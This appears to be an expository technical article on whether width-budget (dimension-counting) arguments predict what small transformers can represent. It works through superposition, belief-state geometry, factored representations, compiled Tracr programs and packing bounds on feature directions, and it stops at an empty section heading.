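# Do dimension-counting arguments predict what small networks can represent?

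## What a width budget is and what it claims

A dimension-counting argument, or width budget, is an estimate of how wide a neural network has to be to do a given task. It compares the number of separate things the network must hold with the number of values that one of its layers carries. If the task involves fifty things and the layer carries sixteen numbers, someone using the argument would conclude that the things cannot fit and so the network cannot do the task. Such arguments are attractive because they need no training run and often no more than a line of arithmetic. They also go wrong easily, because the arithmetic may be correct but answer a different question from the one that matters.

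### The parts of a network

A neural network processes its input in layers. For each input, a layer produces a list of numbers, called its activations, and the length of that list is the layer's width, d. We can picture the list as an arrow in d-dimensional space. Training sets the network's weights, the fixed numbers that determine how each layer computes its list from the one before.

Transformers, the design behind current language models, take in text as tokens (words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary) and keep a separate list of d numbers for each position in the text. The list starts as the token's embedding, taken from a table with one row per token, usually added to a second list that encodes the position. Each later layer adds its output to the list. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual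 stream and compares its dimensions to memory or bandwidth, because a layer's output stays in the sum until another layer removes it.

Two kinds of layer update the list of d numbers at each position. Attention moves information between positions. For each position, it computes weights over the positions available to that position, then adds in a weighted average of what those positions hold. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position alone. It multiplies the list by a matrix, usually to get a longer list, applies the ReLU function, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which turns negative numbers into zero, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to d numbers. An unembedding matrix converts the last list into one score per token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives probabilities.

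The residual stream is the natural place to look for a shortage of dimensions. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, but a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that at layer 25 of a 50-layer transformer, the stream has to connect the neurons in earlier MLP layers with those in later ones, and each group has 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

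Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) note in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that "width" sometimes means the product of the embedding dimension, the number of attention heads (parallel copies of attention within a layer) and the number of bits of precision. A width budget concerns only the embedding dimension, d, and treats heads and bits as separate resources.

### Features and directions

A feature is a property of the input that the network may need to hold, such as "the current digit is 7". Write m for the number of features; in token tasks, m is the vocabulary size. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which shaped most later discussion, calls a representation linear when each feature has its own direction in the space of activations. The layer then holds the sum x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … , where xᵢ is the value of feature i and wᵢ is its direction. Features are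 sparse when k, the number that are non-zero on a given input, is much smaller than m. The identity of the current token is the sparsest case, with k = 1, because only one of the m features is non-zero.

The next layer can read a feature by taking the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. If all the directions have length one and are perpendicular, the result is exactly the feature's value. If the directions overlap, each other active feature adds an error, called interference, equal to that feature's value times the dot product of the two directions.

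Features are often directions, but this is not a general law. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates the strong version of the hypothesis (all features are directions) from the weak one (some are), and lists counterexamples to the strong version. The language models GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, and several others arrange the numbers in addition problems along a spiral. Whether a feature appears as a direction can also depend on how the researcher describes it. In a network that had learned from records of the board game Othello, a linear readout for "black or white" was right 62–75% of the time, while one for "mine or yours" reached 99%. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, treats the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in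 some settings. The m in a width budget is therefore itself a guess about the network, since seven weekdays on a circle take up two dimensions rather than seven.

### The one-per-dimension budget

The simplest width budget gives each feature a direction perpendicular to all the others, which requires d ≥ m. If a combination c₁w₁ + … + cₘwₘ of m non-zero, mutually perpendicular directions equals zero, then its dot product with any wⱼ is also zero. That dot product equals cⱼ times the squared length of wⱼ, so every cⱼ must be zero. The directions are therefore linearly independent, and a space of d dimensions holds at most d independent directions.

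Now take a vocabulary of 50 tokens and a width of 16. The budget requires 50 dimensions and the layer is 34 short. But the step from there to "the network cannot tell the tokens apart" uses several assumptions that the algebra does not supply:

- The network must hold 50 separate features. It could hold a code instead: six yes-or-no features are enough to tell 64 tokens apart.
- Every feature is a direction, with a circle or a spiral ruled out.
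- The directions must be exactly perpendicular. The number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with d, and networks can use them to hold more features than they have dimensions, which is superposition.
- Enough features are on together for interference to add up. With one token at a time, a reading can pick up interference from at most one other feature.
- The readout must return exact values, when it may only need to put the right token first.
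- Everything has to sit in one layer at one position, although attention can fetch information from elsewhere and the inside of an MLP is wider than the stream.

Requiring exact scores is a stronger condition than it seems. The final activations for the 50 tokens form a table with 50 rows and 16 columns. Multiplying it by the unembedding matrix gives a 50-by-50 table of scores with rank at most 16, meaning that at most 16 of its rows are linearly independent. A table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has rank 50. So no network with this output layer can score the right token exactly 1 and every other token exactly 0, whatever its weights and however many layers come before.

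A width of 2 is enough if the only requirement is that the right token gets the highest probability. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) shows this by placing the tokens at distinct points on a circle of radius one and setting the final activations to the right token's point multiplied by a positive number α. A point on the circle has a larger dot product with itself than with any other point on the circle, so the right token always ranks first, and its probability approaches 1 as α grows.

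The same 50 tokens thus require either 50 dimensions or 2, depending on what counts as doing the task. Real language models fall between these extremes, since they have to produce whole probability distributions. At width d, the table of log-probabilities has rank at most d + 1, which rules out most distributions over a large vocabulary. Yet Godey and Artzi prove that two dimensions are enough to match the probability of the single most likely token as closely as one likes. *Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* (Basri and Jacobs, 2026) shows that even a random output matrix allows accurate probabilities for a fairly large number of the top tokens.

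### Existence, precision and learnability

Saying that a network cannot do a task may mean that no weights do the task, that the only weights that do it must be extremely precise or large, or that good weights exist but training does not find them. These claims need different kinds of evidence.

A lower bound on width requires a proof that no weights can do the task at any smaller width. *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention* (Zsámboki, Levi and colleagues, 2025) provides a clean example. In its Set Complement Task, the network sees some distinct tokens from a vocabulary of m and must give equal probability to every token it has not seen. When the input is a single token, that token's score must be lower than the other m − 1 scores, which must all be equal. The scores for all m single-token inputs form a table with rank at least m − 1, because it is a table with constant rows (rank one) minus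 a diagonal table of rank m. Every score passes through the d numbers of the residual stream, so d ≥ m − 1. For 50 tokens, the width must be at least 49, so the crude budget is off by one. The bound depends on the scores being exactly equal, and the rank argument does not work as it stands if a small tolerance is allowed.

A hand-coded network, whose weights a person sets by reasoning, proves that the architecture can represent the task. Zsámboki and colleagues constructed one with a single layer of attention that weights all positions equally. Its width is exactly m − 1, the minimum their bound allows, so the bound cannot be improved. They also trained networks at this minimum, using 8 dimensions for 9 tokens. When the networks included a rescaling step after attention, they learned the task from sequences of three or more tokens and generalized to longer ones.

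Passing a width budget does not prove that weights exist, either. PARITY is the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an even or an odd number of ones. The answer is one bit, so any width budget for it looks trivial. Yet Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, prove that no one-layer transformer of fixed width computes PARITY for strings of every length. Flipping any of the n bits flips the answer, but for a function that one layer can compute, the average number of bits with that effect grows only about as fast as √n. Their hand-coded solution has four layers. The one-layer network lacks depth, which a dimension count does not measure.

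Numerical precision needs the closest check in hand-coded networks. Fifty evenly spaced points on a circle are 7.2 degrees apart, so before scaling, the right token scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.992. The margin between the right answer and the best wrong one is 0.008, and the scaling factor α has to be about 670 before the right token gets 99% of the probability. The margin shrinks with the square of the vocabulary size. At 131,072 tokens it is about one part in a billion. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is accurate to roughly seven decimal digits, so it rounds the two scores to the same number, and weights that work in exact arithmetic would fail when the network is run.

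The tradeoff between width and precision is known exactly for one task. *Complexity-theoretic tradeoffs between precision and expressivity in transformers* (2026) considers a one-layer transformer that must test whether two strings of b bits are equal, using a single attention head that passes along one number. For a particular way of presenting the strings, the minimum fixed-point precision is b/2 bits, rounded up. One way to guard against solutions that depend on ever finer precision is to require a margin. In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) count an answer only if its score clears a fixed threshold, because otherwise a network can be right with confidence that approaches zero as inputs get longer.

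The same paper distinguishes expressivity (suitable weights exist) from learnability (training reaches them), again with PARITY as the standard example. Transformers with layer normalisation, which rescales the activations, can represent PARITY but in practice fail to learn it. According to Kövér and colleagues, this is because the weights that compute PARITY on long inputs occupy such a small region of weight space that a random starting point almost surely misses it.

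A network can be wide enough to represent a language but still too narrow to learn it through training. Godey and Artzi trained a transformer of width 576 on an artificial language in which each sequence is one symbol repeated over and over. Two dimensions are enough in principle to represent this language, with the symbols placed on a circle, and 576 dimensions leave room to spread them out more. The network learned the language when the vocabulary was small but failed with 131,072 symbols at every learning rate they tried. They attribute the failure to the error signal, which has one entry per vocabulary token and must pass back through d dimensions to reach the rest of the network. In the language models they measured, the signal lost 95–99% of its size in that step.

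That explanation is plausible, but too little training per symbol could also explain the result. The amount of training stayed fixed while the vocabulary grew, and at 64 tokens per sequence, the largest vocabulary had only about five sequences per symbol. A second experiment kept the data and the body of a two-billion-parameter model constant and varied only the rank of the output layer. The model with rank 4,096 reached the final loss of the rank-32 model about 16 times faster. But a low rank also restricts which distributions the model can express, so this experiment does not separate the two effects.

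A failed training run is evidence about one training recipe. Kozachinskiy and colleagues note that a run may fail because the model is so large that it overfits its training data, because the error landscape is too rugged for the training method, or because no suitable weights exist. The failure alone does not show which of these is the cause. A successful run shows that suitable weights exist, that they work at the precision of the run, and that the recipe finds them. One working network is also enough to disprove a supposed minimum width. *Understanding Counting in Small Transformers* (2024) reports perfect accuracy at counting tokens with embeddings narrower than the alphabet, so d ≥ m cannot be a requirement for that task.

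### The order of work

The first step in a careful width budget is to establish which properties the task involves, how many are on at once, and how exact the answer has to be. The next is to estimate how many directions fit into d dimensions at the overlap the task can tolerate. The budget also has to account for readout, because a layer can contain features that the next layer has no simple way to recover. Computing with features may take more width than storing them, so the budget should include that extra width. The last step is to compare the total with real networks, both hand-coded and trained, and to state whether the number is a claim about existence, precision or training.

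## Counting the quantities a task needs

The largest errors in a width budget come from counting what the network must hold, because different ways of counting the same information give very different totals. For example, five independent switches with three positions each have 3⁵ = 243 possible settings together. Using one yes-or-no feature per setting gives a count of 243, while using one per position of each switch gives 15. Both counts include redundant features. Exactly one of the 243 features is on at a time, so the last one follows from the other 242. Similarly, each switch needs only two features, for a total of ten. A layer could even hold each switch's position as a single number (0, 1 or 2), which takes five dimensions in total.

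If a network could represent only one quantity per dimension, a network of width 120 would be too narrow by the first count but would have most of its width free by the others. The gap widens quickly as the number of parts grows. Ten switches give 59,048 dimensions by the first count and 20 by the second.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, give a criterion for splitting a property into smaller ones. They let a feature occupy several dimensions and call it reducible if some rotation and shift separates it into two parts that either vary independently or are never active together. If latitude and longitude vary independently, a location counts as two features. A dog's breed splits into one feature per breed, since no two are active together. The circle of weekdays does not split in either way, because a point's two coordinates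 depend on each other, so it counts as a single feature. Interventions on such circles in the language models Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B gave evidence that both models use them to add days or months.

By this criterion the five switches are separate features, and someone who counts 243 has not split them. But the criterion also depends on the data, and the switches would split less cleanly if they tended to move together.

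### Belief states

A network that predicts text usually has to work with probabilities rather than known positions, because the text only partly reveals the state of whatever produced it. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) use the theory of optimal prediction to work out what a predictor has to track. Their data come from hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and emit a token at each move. The belief state is the list of probabilities that an ideal predictor assigns to the hidden states after seeing the tokens so far.

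One example repeats a cycle of three tokens: a 0, then a 1, then a random bit. Before any tokens arrive, an ideal predictor gives each stage of the cycle a probability of 1/3. Suppose the first token is a 1. It came either from the stage that always emits a 1 or from the random stage, which emits a 1 half the time, so the first source is twice as likely. The predictor now gives a probability of 2/3 to the random stage coming next and 1/3 to the 0 stage. If the next token is also a 1, it must have come from the random stage, so the token after it will be a 0.

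The general rule fits on one line. Let the row vector η hold the current probabilities, and let entry (i, j) of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ be the probability of emitting token x while moving from state i to state j. The new belief state is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where **1** is a column of ones and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one again.

A belief state contains more than the prediction for the next token. In the example, 0 and 1 are equally likely both at the start and after the sequence 01, but after 01 the next token must be the random bit, and the one after it must be 0. A budget that counted only next-token probabilities would not distinguish these two situations.

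Three probabilities that add up to one have two degrees of freedom, so the belief states of a three-state source, however many there are, are points in a triangle. The ideal belief states of one such source, Mess3, form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer of width 64 on Mess3, used linear regression to map its activations to the belief states, and found the fractal in a two-dimensional subspace. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs as a control, the pattern disappeared.

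Another source emits two random bits followed by their exclusive-or. It has 36 distinct belief states, which fit into four dimensions. Distances between the network's representations of these states closely matched the distances between the ideal belief states (R² = 0.95), but not the distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The final layer alone did not contain the full belief state, and the regression recovered it only from the activations of all layers together. A dimension count that assumes one layer holds the whole belief state can therefore overestimate the dimensions that layer needs.

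### Joint and factored counts

When a source has several parts, a predictor can store one probability for each combination of hidden states (the joint description) or a separate belief state for each part (the factored description). Suppose there are two parts, each with states A and B, and the first is in state A with probability p and the second with probability q. If the beliefs are independent, the four combinations have probabilities pq, p(1 − q), (1 − p)q and (1 − p)(1 − q). These add up to one, so the joint description varies in three dimensions. The factored description needs only two, because all four probabilities can be computed from p and q. The joint description's third dimension holds the product pq, which a later layer can compute if needed.

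For parts with s₁, s₂, …, sₙ states, the joint description takes s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ − 1 dimensions, and the factored one takes (s₁ − 1) + (s₂ − 1) + … + (sₙ − 1). The factored description loses no information as long as the beliefs about the parts stay independent. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) prove that the beliefs stay independent if they start independent and, for every token x, the joint matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is a tensor product of one matrix per part. Each entry of the joint matrix is then a product of one entry from each part's matrix, and a new token updates the belief about each part separately.

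The main experiment tests which description a trained network uses. The data source has five parts. Three are copies of Mess3, each emitting one of three sub-tokens, and two are copies of a source called Bloch Walk, each emitting one of four. Bloch Walk has no finite set of hidden states, but its belief state, like that of Mess3, varies in two dimensions. At each step the network receives a single integer that stands for the combination of all five sub-tokens, and nothing in the data indicates that the integer has parts. The 3³ × 4² = 432 combinations and a start-of-sequence marker make a vocabulary of 433 tokens.

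The network was a transformer with four layers and width 120, trained only to predict the next token in eight-token sequences. The joint description predicts that its activations vary in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, and the factored description predicts 5 × 2 = 10.

Shai and colleagues (2026) measured the number of dimensions in use with principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. They counted how many of these directions were needed to account for 95% of the variance. By this measure, the ideal joint description would need 135 dimensions and the factored one 10. The network used about 100 before training and 11 afterwards. Linear regression recovered all five belief states from the activations.

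The five parts also occupied nearly perpendicular subspaces. When the researchers varied one part at a time, the dimensions for each part added up to 14, compared with 12 for all the parts together. If the parts had shared many directions, the sum would have been much larger than 12.

A network of width 120 cannot fit 242 dimensions, so the main result could be due to limited width. The researchers therefore trained networks of up to width 480, about twice what the joint description needs, and these also used the factored description. Sequences of 33 and 101 tokens gave similar results. Recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time, were also closer to the factored count than to the joint count, although a simple one of width 64 spread its activations over about 16 dimensions.

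The right count also depends on the part of the network being examined. The embedding table has a separate row for each of the 433 tokens, but after training its rows varied appreciably in only about 12 dimensions. The sub-tokens account for this number. Three of them have three possible values and take two dimensions each, and two have four possible values and take three dimensions each, so the total is 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12.

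The same arithmetic applies to the output. Because the parts are independent, the probability of a token is the product of five sub-token probabilities, and its logarithm is the sum of five terms. The unembedding matrix can therefore compute the right score for each of the 432 combinations from twelve numbers in the last layer. A budget based on vocabulary size would be 36 times as large.

These results show how many dimensions the trained networks used, which is different from the critical width. The narrowest transformer in the study had width 48, several times the factored count, so the experiment doesn't show whether training would succeed at width 12. The 95% threshold also leaves out anything a network stores in low-variance directions.

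### When the parts affect each other

Some dependence between parts does not increase the number of dimensions the network uses. In a second experiment, each part's behaviour depended on the sub-token that the preceding part had just emitted, and the transformer again ended up using about ten dimensions. This influence passes through tokens in the network's input, so the network can account for it and still update each belief separately.

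Noise is more damaging, as Shai and colleagues (2026) found when they replaced a fraction of the tokens with random ones. A genuine token carries information about all five parts, a random one carries none, and the predictor cannot tell them apart. Its beliefs about the parts therefore become correlated, and the factored description leaves out that correlation. With up to 5% of tokens replaced, the networks stayed close to the factored count, but from 10% upwards they ended up using more dimensions. At every noise level, they first collapsed to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps and expanded only later. So the number of dimensions this task needs depends on how accurate the predictions have to be, and the number a network uses depends on how long it has trained.

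In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) extend the analysis to parts that influence each other in both directions. The parts are agents, simple machines that each take in a symbol, update a hidden state and emit a symbol to other agents. The paper proves that beliefs about the agents stay separable if those beliefs start out uncorrelated and the predictor sees every symbol the agents exchange. Feedback adds to the count because the predictor must also track symbols that one agent has emitted but the next has not yet received.

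In one experiment, N agents pass symbols around a ring. Each agent has three hidden states and three symbols in transit, which makes nine combinations. The joint description therefore takes 9ᴺ − 1 dimensions and the factored one takes 8N. For three agents, that is 728 and 24. These are upper limits, since the beliefs that occur in practice vary mostly along fewer directions. At the 95% threshold, the joint beliefs would need 19, 52 and 124 dimensions for three, four and five agents. The trained transformers needed far fewer, within one dimension of the number for the factored beliefs. For three agents, the number barely changed between transformer widths of 60 and 240.

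Ehrlich and colleagues also checked whether the networks use these representations. They replaced the part of the activations that encodes the belief about one agent with its value from another sequence. In a loop of two agents, this moved the network's prediction about 98% of the way to the one an ideal predictor would make with the altered belief. The method worked less well in two other loops, and in one case it moved the prediction away from the target. They have no explanation for this yet.

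Hiding some of the symbols removes much of the saving in dimensions. Ehrlich and colleagues used two agents with five hidden states each and trained some networks on both agents' symbols and others on only one agent's. The hidden symbols still affect both agents, so anything the predictor infers about one agent affects what it should infer about the other, and its beliefs about the two can no longer be separated. By the variance measure, the ideal belief state grows from 8 dimensions to about 22. The average for the trained networks rose from 16 dimensions to 27, with an increase in all ten comparisons.

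The theory correctly predicted the direction of the change, but the networks that saw everything used twice as many dimensions as predicted. The vocabulary shrank from nine tokens to three in the same step, so a task with a smaller vocabulary can need more dimensions.

Ehrlich and colleagues point out that none of these measurements can detect superposition. Each is based on variance, so its count can never exceed the width of the layer, however many features the layer holds.

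### Compiled programs

Another way to find out what a task needs is to start with a network whose variables are all known and narrow it until it fails. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, built a compiler that makes such networks. It translates readable programs in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to attention and MLP layers, into transformer weights. Tracr gives every variable its own perpendicular dimensions for the whole depth of the network, often with one dimension per possible value, so a compiled network is in effect a working implementation of a budget that allots one quantity to each dimension.

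One program computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that were the letter x. The compiled network has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, including the tokens, positions and a constant, and the other two hold "this token is x" and the fraction. Lindner and colleagues froze the weights and trained a single matrix to translate between the original 14 dimensions and a narrower residual stream. A stream with 6 dimensions worked essentially as well as the original.

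In a version of width 8, the compression had discarded the letters other than x, which the program does not need. The feature "this token is x" partly shared a direction with the input feature it came from, since both carry the same information. The positions also overlapped. For a sorting program, the compiled network used one dimension for each place a token could move to, whereas the compressed network appeared to use a single number and still sorted almost perfectly.

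In *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues compressed Tracr networks further to test whether superposition would appear. They used two programs, one that reverses sequences and one that sorts them, on sequences of up to five symbols from a vocabulary of five. Their compression method adds a ReLU, which can remove small amounts of interference.

To count features without being limited by the width, they trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations. This is a small network that rewrites each list of activations as a combination of directions from a larger learned set, with a penalty that keeps most of them at zero. If pᵢ is direction i's share of the total activation over many inputs, the number of effective features is

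F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

Four directions with equal shares of the activation give F = 4. If one direction has 97% and the other three have 1% each, F is about 1.2. By this definition, a layer is in superposition when F is larger than d.

The reversal program compiles to a width of 45 but has about 12 effective features, and the sorting program has about 10. Transformers trained from scratch on the same tasks had the same numbers of effective features. As compression narrowed the reversal network, the ratio of effective features to width (F/d) rose from about 0.3 towards 1 and then levelled off. Below that width, F fell along with d, and performance declined and then collapsed.

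Bereska and colleagues suggest that the networks did not use superposition because algorithmic features are active too often. Features can share dimensions only if few of them are active at once, but the researchers argue that operations on sequences need consistent activity across inputs. They call this explanation likely but did not test it by varying how often the features are active.

The explanation has some support. The same measure found about 20 effective features per dimension in one layer of the language model Pythia-70M, so it can detect superposition where features are sparse. But the position features in Lindner and colleagues' compressed network did overlap, and that network was also running an algorithm. The researchers attribute the overlap to these features being sparse and never active together. In a compiled program with five symbols, each symbol's feature is active about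 a fifth of the time. A reversal program with a thousand symbols would perform the same operation with much sparser features. Repeating the experiment with larger vocabularies would show whether the algorithm or the small vocabulary is responsible.

The compression method could also explain part of the collapse. Its training objective gave a weight of 1 to reproducing the original network's activations at every layer and only 0.01 to producing the right output. A narrow network that solved the task with a different internal code would score badly on this objective. The collapse therefore shows where this training method fails, and a narrower network that reverses a sequence may well exist. The networks trained from scratch are better evidence that the counts of 12 and 10 come from the tasks, because they did not start from the compiled weights.

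Even so, F is a doubtful measure of the width a task needs. Bereska and colleagues interpret it as the smallest number of neurons that can carry the features without interference, an interpretation that assumes one neuron per effective feature. If 50 equally common tokens each have their own direction, F is 50, but two dimensions are enough to rank the right token first.

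## Counting how many features fit in a given width

A layer can hold more features than it has dimensions if few of them are on at once and the network can filter out some of the interference. The smallest example has two yes-or-no features and a layer that carries a single number, h. The first feature adds 1 to h and the second subtracts 1. A later layer reads the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). Both readings are right unless both features are on, in which case their contributions cancel and the network reads both as off.

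*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares this shared code with a dedicated code, which gives the whole dimension to the first feature and always reports the second as off. Suppose each feature is on with probability p, independently of the other. The shared code makes two errors whenever both features are on, so it averages 2p² errors per input. The dedicated code makes one error whenever the second feature is on, so it averages p errors per input. Sharing makes fewer errors if p is below 1/2, and far fewer if the features are rare. At p = 0.01, the shared code makes one error for every 50 that the dedicated code makes.

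The ReLU is essential here because without it, the output for the first feature would be −1 whenever only the second was on. Even the best linear readout leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained, however rare the features are.

### The toy model of superposition

Most research on superposition starts from a small network that Elhage and colleagues trained in 2022 to compress a list of features and then rebuild it. The input x contains m feature values. Each value is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A matrix W with d rows and m columns compresses the input to h = Wx, so column i of W is the direction wᵢ of feature i. The network rebuilds the input with the same matrix, transposed, plus a list of learned constants b and a ReLU:

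x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Entry (i, j) of WᵀW is the dot product wᵢ·wⱼ. Before the constant and the ReLU, output i is therefore xᵢ times the squared length of wᵢ, plus interference of (wᵢ·wⱼ)xⱼ from every other feature j. Training adjusts W and b to minimise the loss

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

where the importance Iᵢ sets how much an error on feature i counts.

Without the ReLU, the network gives the d most important features perpendicular directions and drops the rest. Interference of either sign adds to a linear network's error, so representing an extra feature never lowers the total error. With the ReLU, negative interference on a feature that is off adds no error, because the output is still zero. A slightly negative constant bᵢ also removes small amounts of positive interference. It shrinks the true values too, which the network offsets by lengthening the directions.

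These tricks work only if few features are active at once. With five features at 90% sparsity, 59% of inputs have no active features, 33% have one and only 8% have two or more. At 50% sparsity, 81% of inputs have two or more, so interference from several features adds up or disturbs other active features.

Elhage and colleagues trained the network to fit five features of different importance into two dimensions. When all features were always on, it represented only the two most important ones, in perpendicular directions. At 80% sparsity it represented four features as two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

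How a network represents a feature depends on the feature's importance as well as its sparsity. In an experiment with two features and one dimension, the researchers varied the importance of the second feature from a tenth to ten times that of the first. Depending on importance and sparsity, the network left out the second feature, paired it with the first or gave it the whole dimension. The boundaries between these outcomes were sharp. Formulas for the loss of each arrangement explain this, since the best arrangement changes abruptly where the loss curves cross.

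### Shares of a dimension

To measure how much room each feature gets, Elhage and colleagues define its dimensionality, or share of a dimension, as

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ·wⱼ)²,

where ‖wᵢ‖ is the length of wᵢ, ŵᵢ is the same direction rescaled to length one, and the sum includes feature i itself. If all directions have length one, the share is 1 divided by the sum of squared overlaps. A feature perpendicular to all others has a share of 1.

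In an opposite pair, each feature has a squared overlap of 1 with itself and (−1)² = 1 with its partner, so its share is 1/2. In a regular pentagon, each direction has two neighbours at 72° and two more at 144°. The squared cosines of these angles are about 0.095 and 0.655. The sum is 1 + 2 × 0.095 + 2 × 0.655 = 2.5, so each share is 2/5. The same calculation works for the other shapes that appeared in training:

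| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Share of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

These shapes also appeared in a wider network with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. The network split its space into perpendicular blocks and placed a small shape in each, so features in different blocks did not interfere. Pairs were the most common shape over a wide range of sparsity. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the neat geometry is at least partly a quirk of the toy model.

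In every row of the table, the shares add up to the number of dimensions. In general they can add up to less but never to more. To see why, let M = WWᵀ, which is the sum of wⱼwⱼᵀ over all features, and suppose that the directions span the whole space, so that M has an inverse. The share of feature i is then (wᵢ·wᵢ)² / (wᵢᵀMwᵢ). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

(wᵢ·wᵢ)² ≤ (wᵢᵀMwᵢ)(wᵢᵀM⁻¹wᵢ),

so the share is at most wᵢᵀM⁻¹wᵢ. Added up over all features, these upper limits equal the sum of the diagonal entries of M⁻¹M, which is d. If the directions span only part of the space, the same argument gives a smaller total.

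*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) calls the same quantity capacity and describes training as dividing a fixed total among the features. In its toy model, many features get either a full dimension or nothing, depending on their importance. Sharing helps only for features of middling importance whose values are "spiky" enough, meaning that the ratio of the average fourth power to the square of the average second power is more than three. Shi and colleagues point out that this threshold is specific to one particular loss and to independent features with an average of zero. For example, suppose a feature is on with probability p and, when on, is equally likely to be +1 or −1. Its ratio is p/p² = 1/p, so it passes the threshold when it is on less than a third of the time.

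Having only d dimensions does not limit the number of features, because each feature's share of a dimension can be arbitrarily small. If 10,000 features divide 512 dimensions equally, each gets about a twentieth of a dimension. Whether that is enough to represent a feature depends on how much the features' directions overlap.

### How small the overlaps can be

The Welch bound gives a minimum for the largest overlap among m directions of length one in d dimensions, where m is larger than d. Its proof uses the m-by-m table of dot products, WᵀW:

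- The diagonal entries are all 1, so the table's eigenvalues add up to m.
- At most d eigenvalues are non-zero. The sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal, which makes it at least m²/d.
- The sum of squared eigenvalues equals the sum of all the squared entries. Taking away the m diagonal entries leaves at least m²/d − m for the m(m − 1) entries off the diagonal.

The average squared overlap is therefore at least (m − d)/(d(m − 1)), and the largest overlap cannot be smaller than the square root of the average:

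max |wᵢ·wⱼ| ≥ √((m − d) / (d(m − 1))).

For 10,000 directions in 512 dimensions, the bound is √(9,488 / (512 × 9,999)), or about 0.043. It stays below 1/√512 ≈ 0.044 however many directions we add, so we can't use it to determine when the space is full. A set of directions reaches the bound only if all its pairs overlap by the same amount. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) gives the maximum size of such a set as d(d + 1)/2, which is 131,328 for d = 512.

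We can use random directions to estimate how many fit if we allow somewhat more overlap. The squared overlap of two random directions in d dimensions averages 1/d, so a typical overlap is about 0.044 when d = 512. Among m = 10,000 directions, the largest overlap is much higher because there are about 50 million pairs. The probability that a given pair overlaps by more than ε is at most 2exp(−dε²/2), so the expected number of such pairs is less than m²exp(−dε²/2). This bound equals one at ε = 2√(ln m / d), which is about 0.27 here. The expected number of pairs above 0.27 is therefore less than one, so some set of 10,000 directions must have none. The bound is slightly loose, and the largest overlap in a typical random draw is closer to 0.25.

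The largest overlap is smaller when directions are placed carefully than when they are drawn at random. Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, started with random directions and adjusted them step by step to shrink the largest overlaps. For 10,000 directions in 512 dimensions, the formula fitted to the results gives a largest overlap of about 0.09, compared with 0.23 from the corresponding formula for the best of 1,000 random draws.

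Solving the random estimate for m shows that at least exp(dε²/4) directions fit in d dimensions if the task tolerates overlaps up to ε, so the guaranteed number grows exponentially with width. At a tolerance of 0.27, that is about 11,000 directions in 512 dimensions and 127 million in 1,024. At a tolerance of 0.1, however, the formula guarantees only three directions in 512 dimensions, although 512 perpendicular ones fit. The formula guarantees 10,000 directions at that tolerance only when the width reaches about 3,700. A small network's layers may therefore be too narrow to benefit from the exponential growth.

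A packing count is based on pairs of directions, but a network often has to handle combinations of features. Three directions at 120° to each other are as far apart as three directions in a plane can be. But as Shi and colleagues note, they add up to zero, so an input with all three features equally on produces the same activations as an empty input, and no readout can tell the two apart. The limit on how many features a network can read at once is separate from the packing limit and can be much tighter.

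Information capacity rarely limits how many features fit in a layer. If a layer has 512 numbers and each can take 256 distinguishable values, it can carry 4,096 bits. Recording which 10 of 10,000 yes-or-no features are on takes about 111 bits.

### Overlapping tokens in language models

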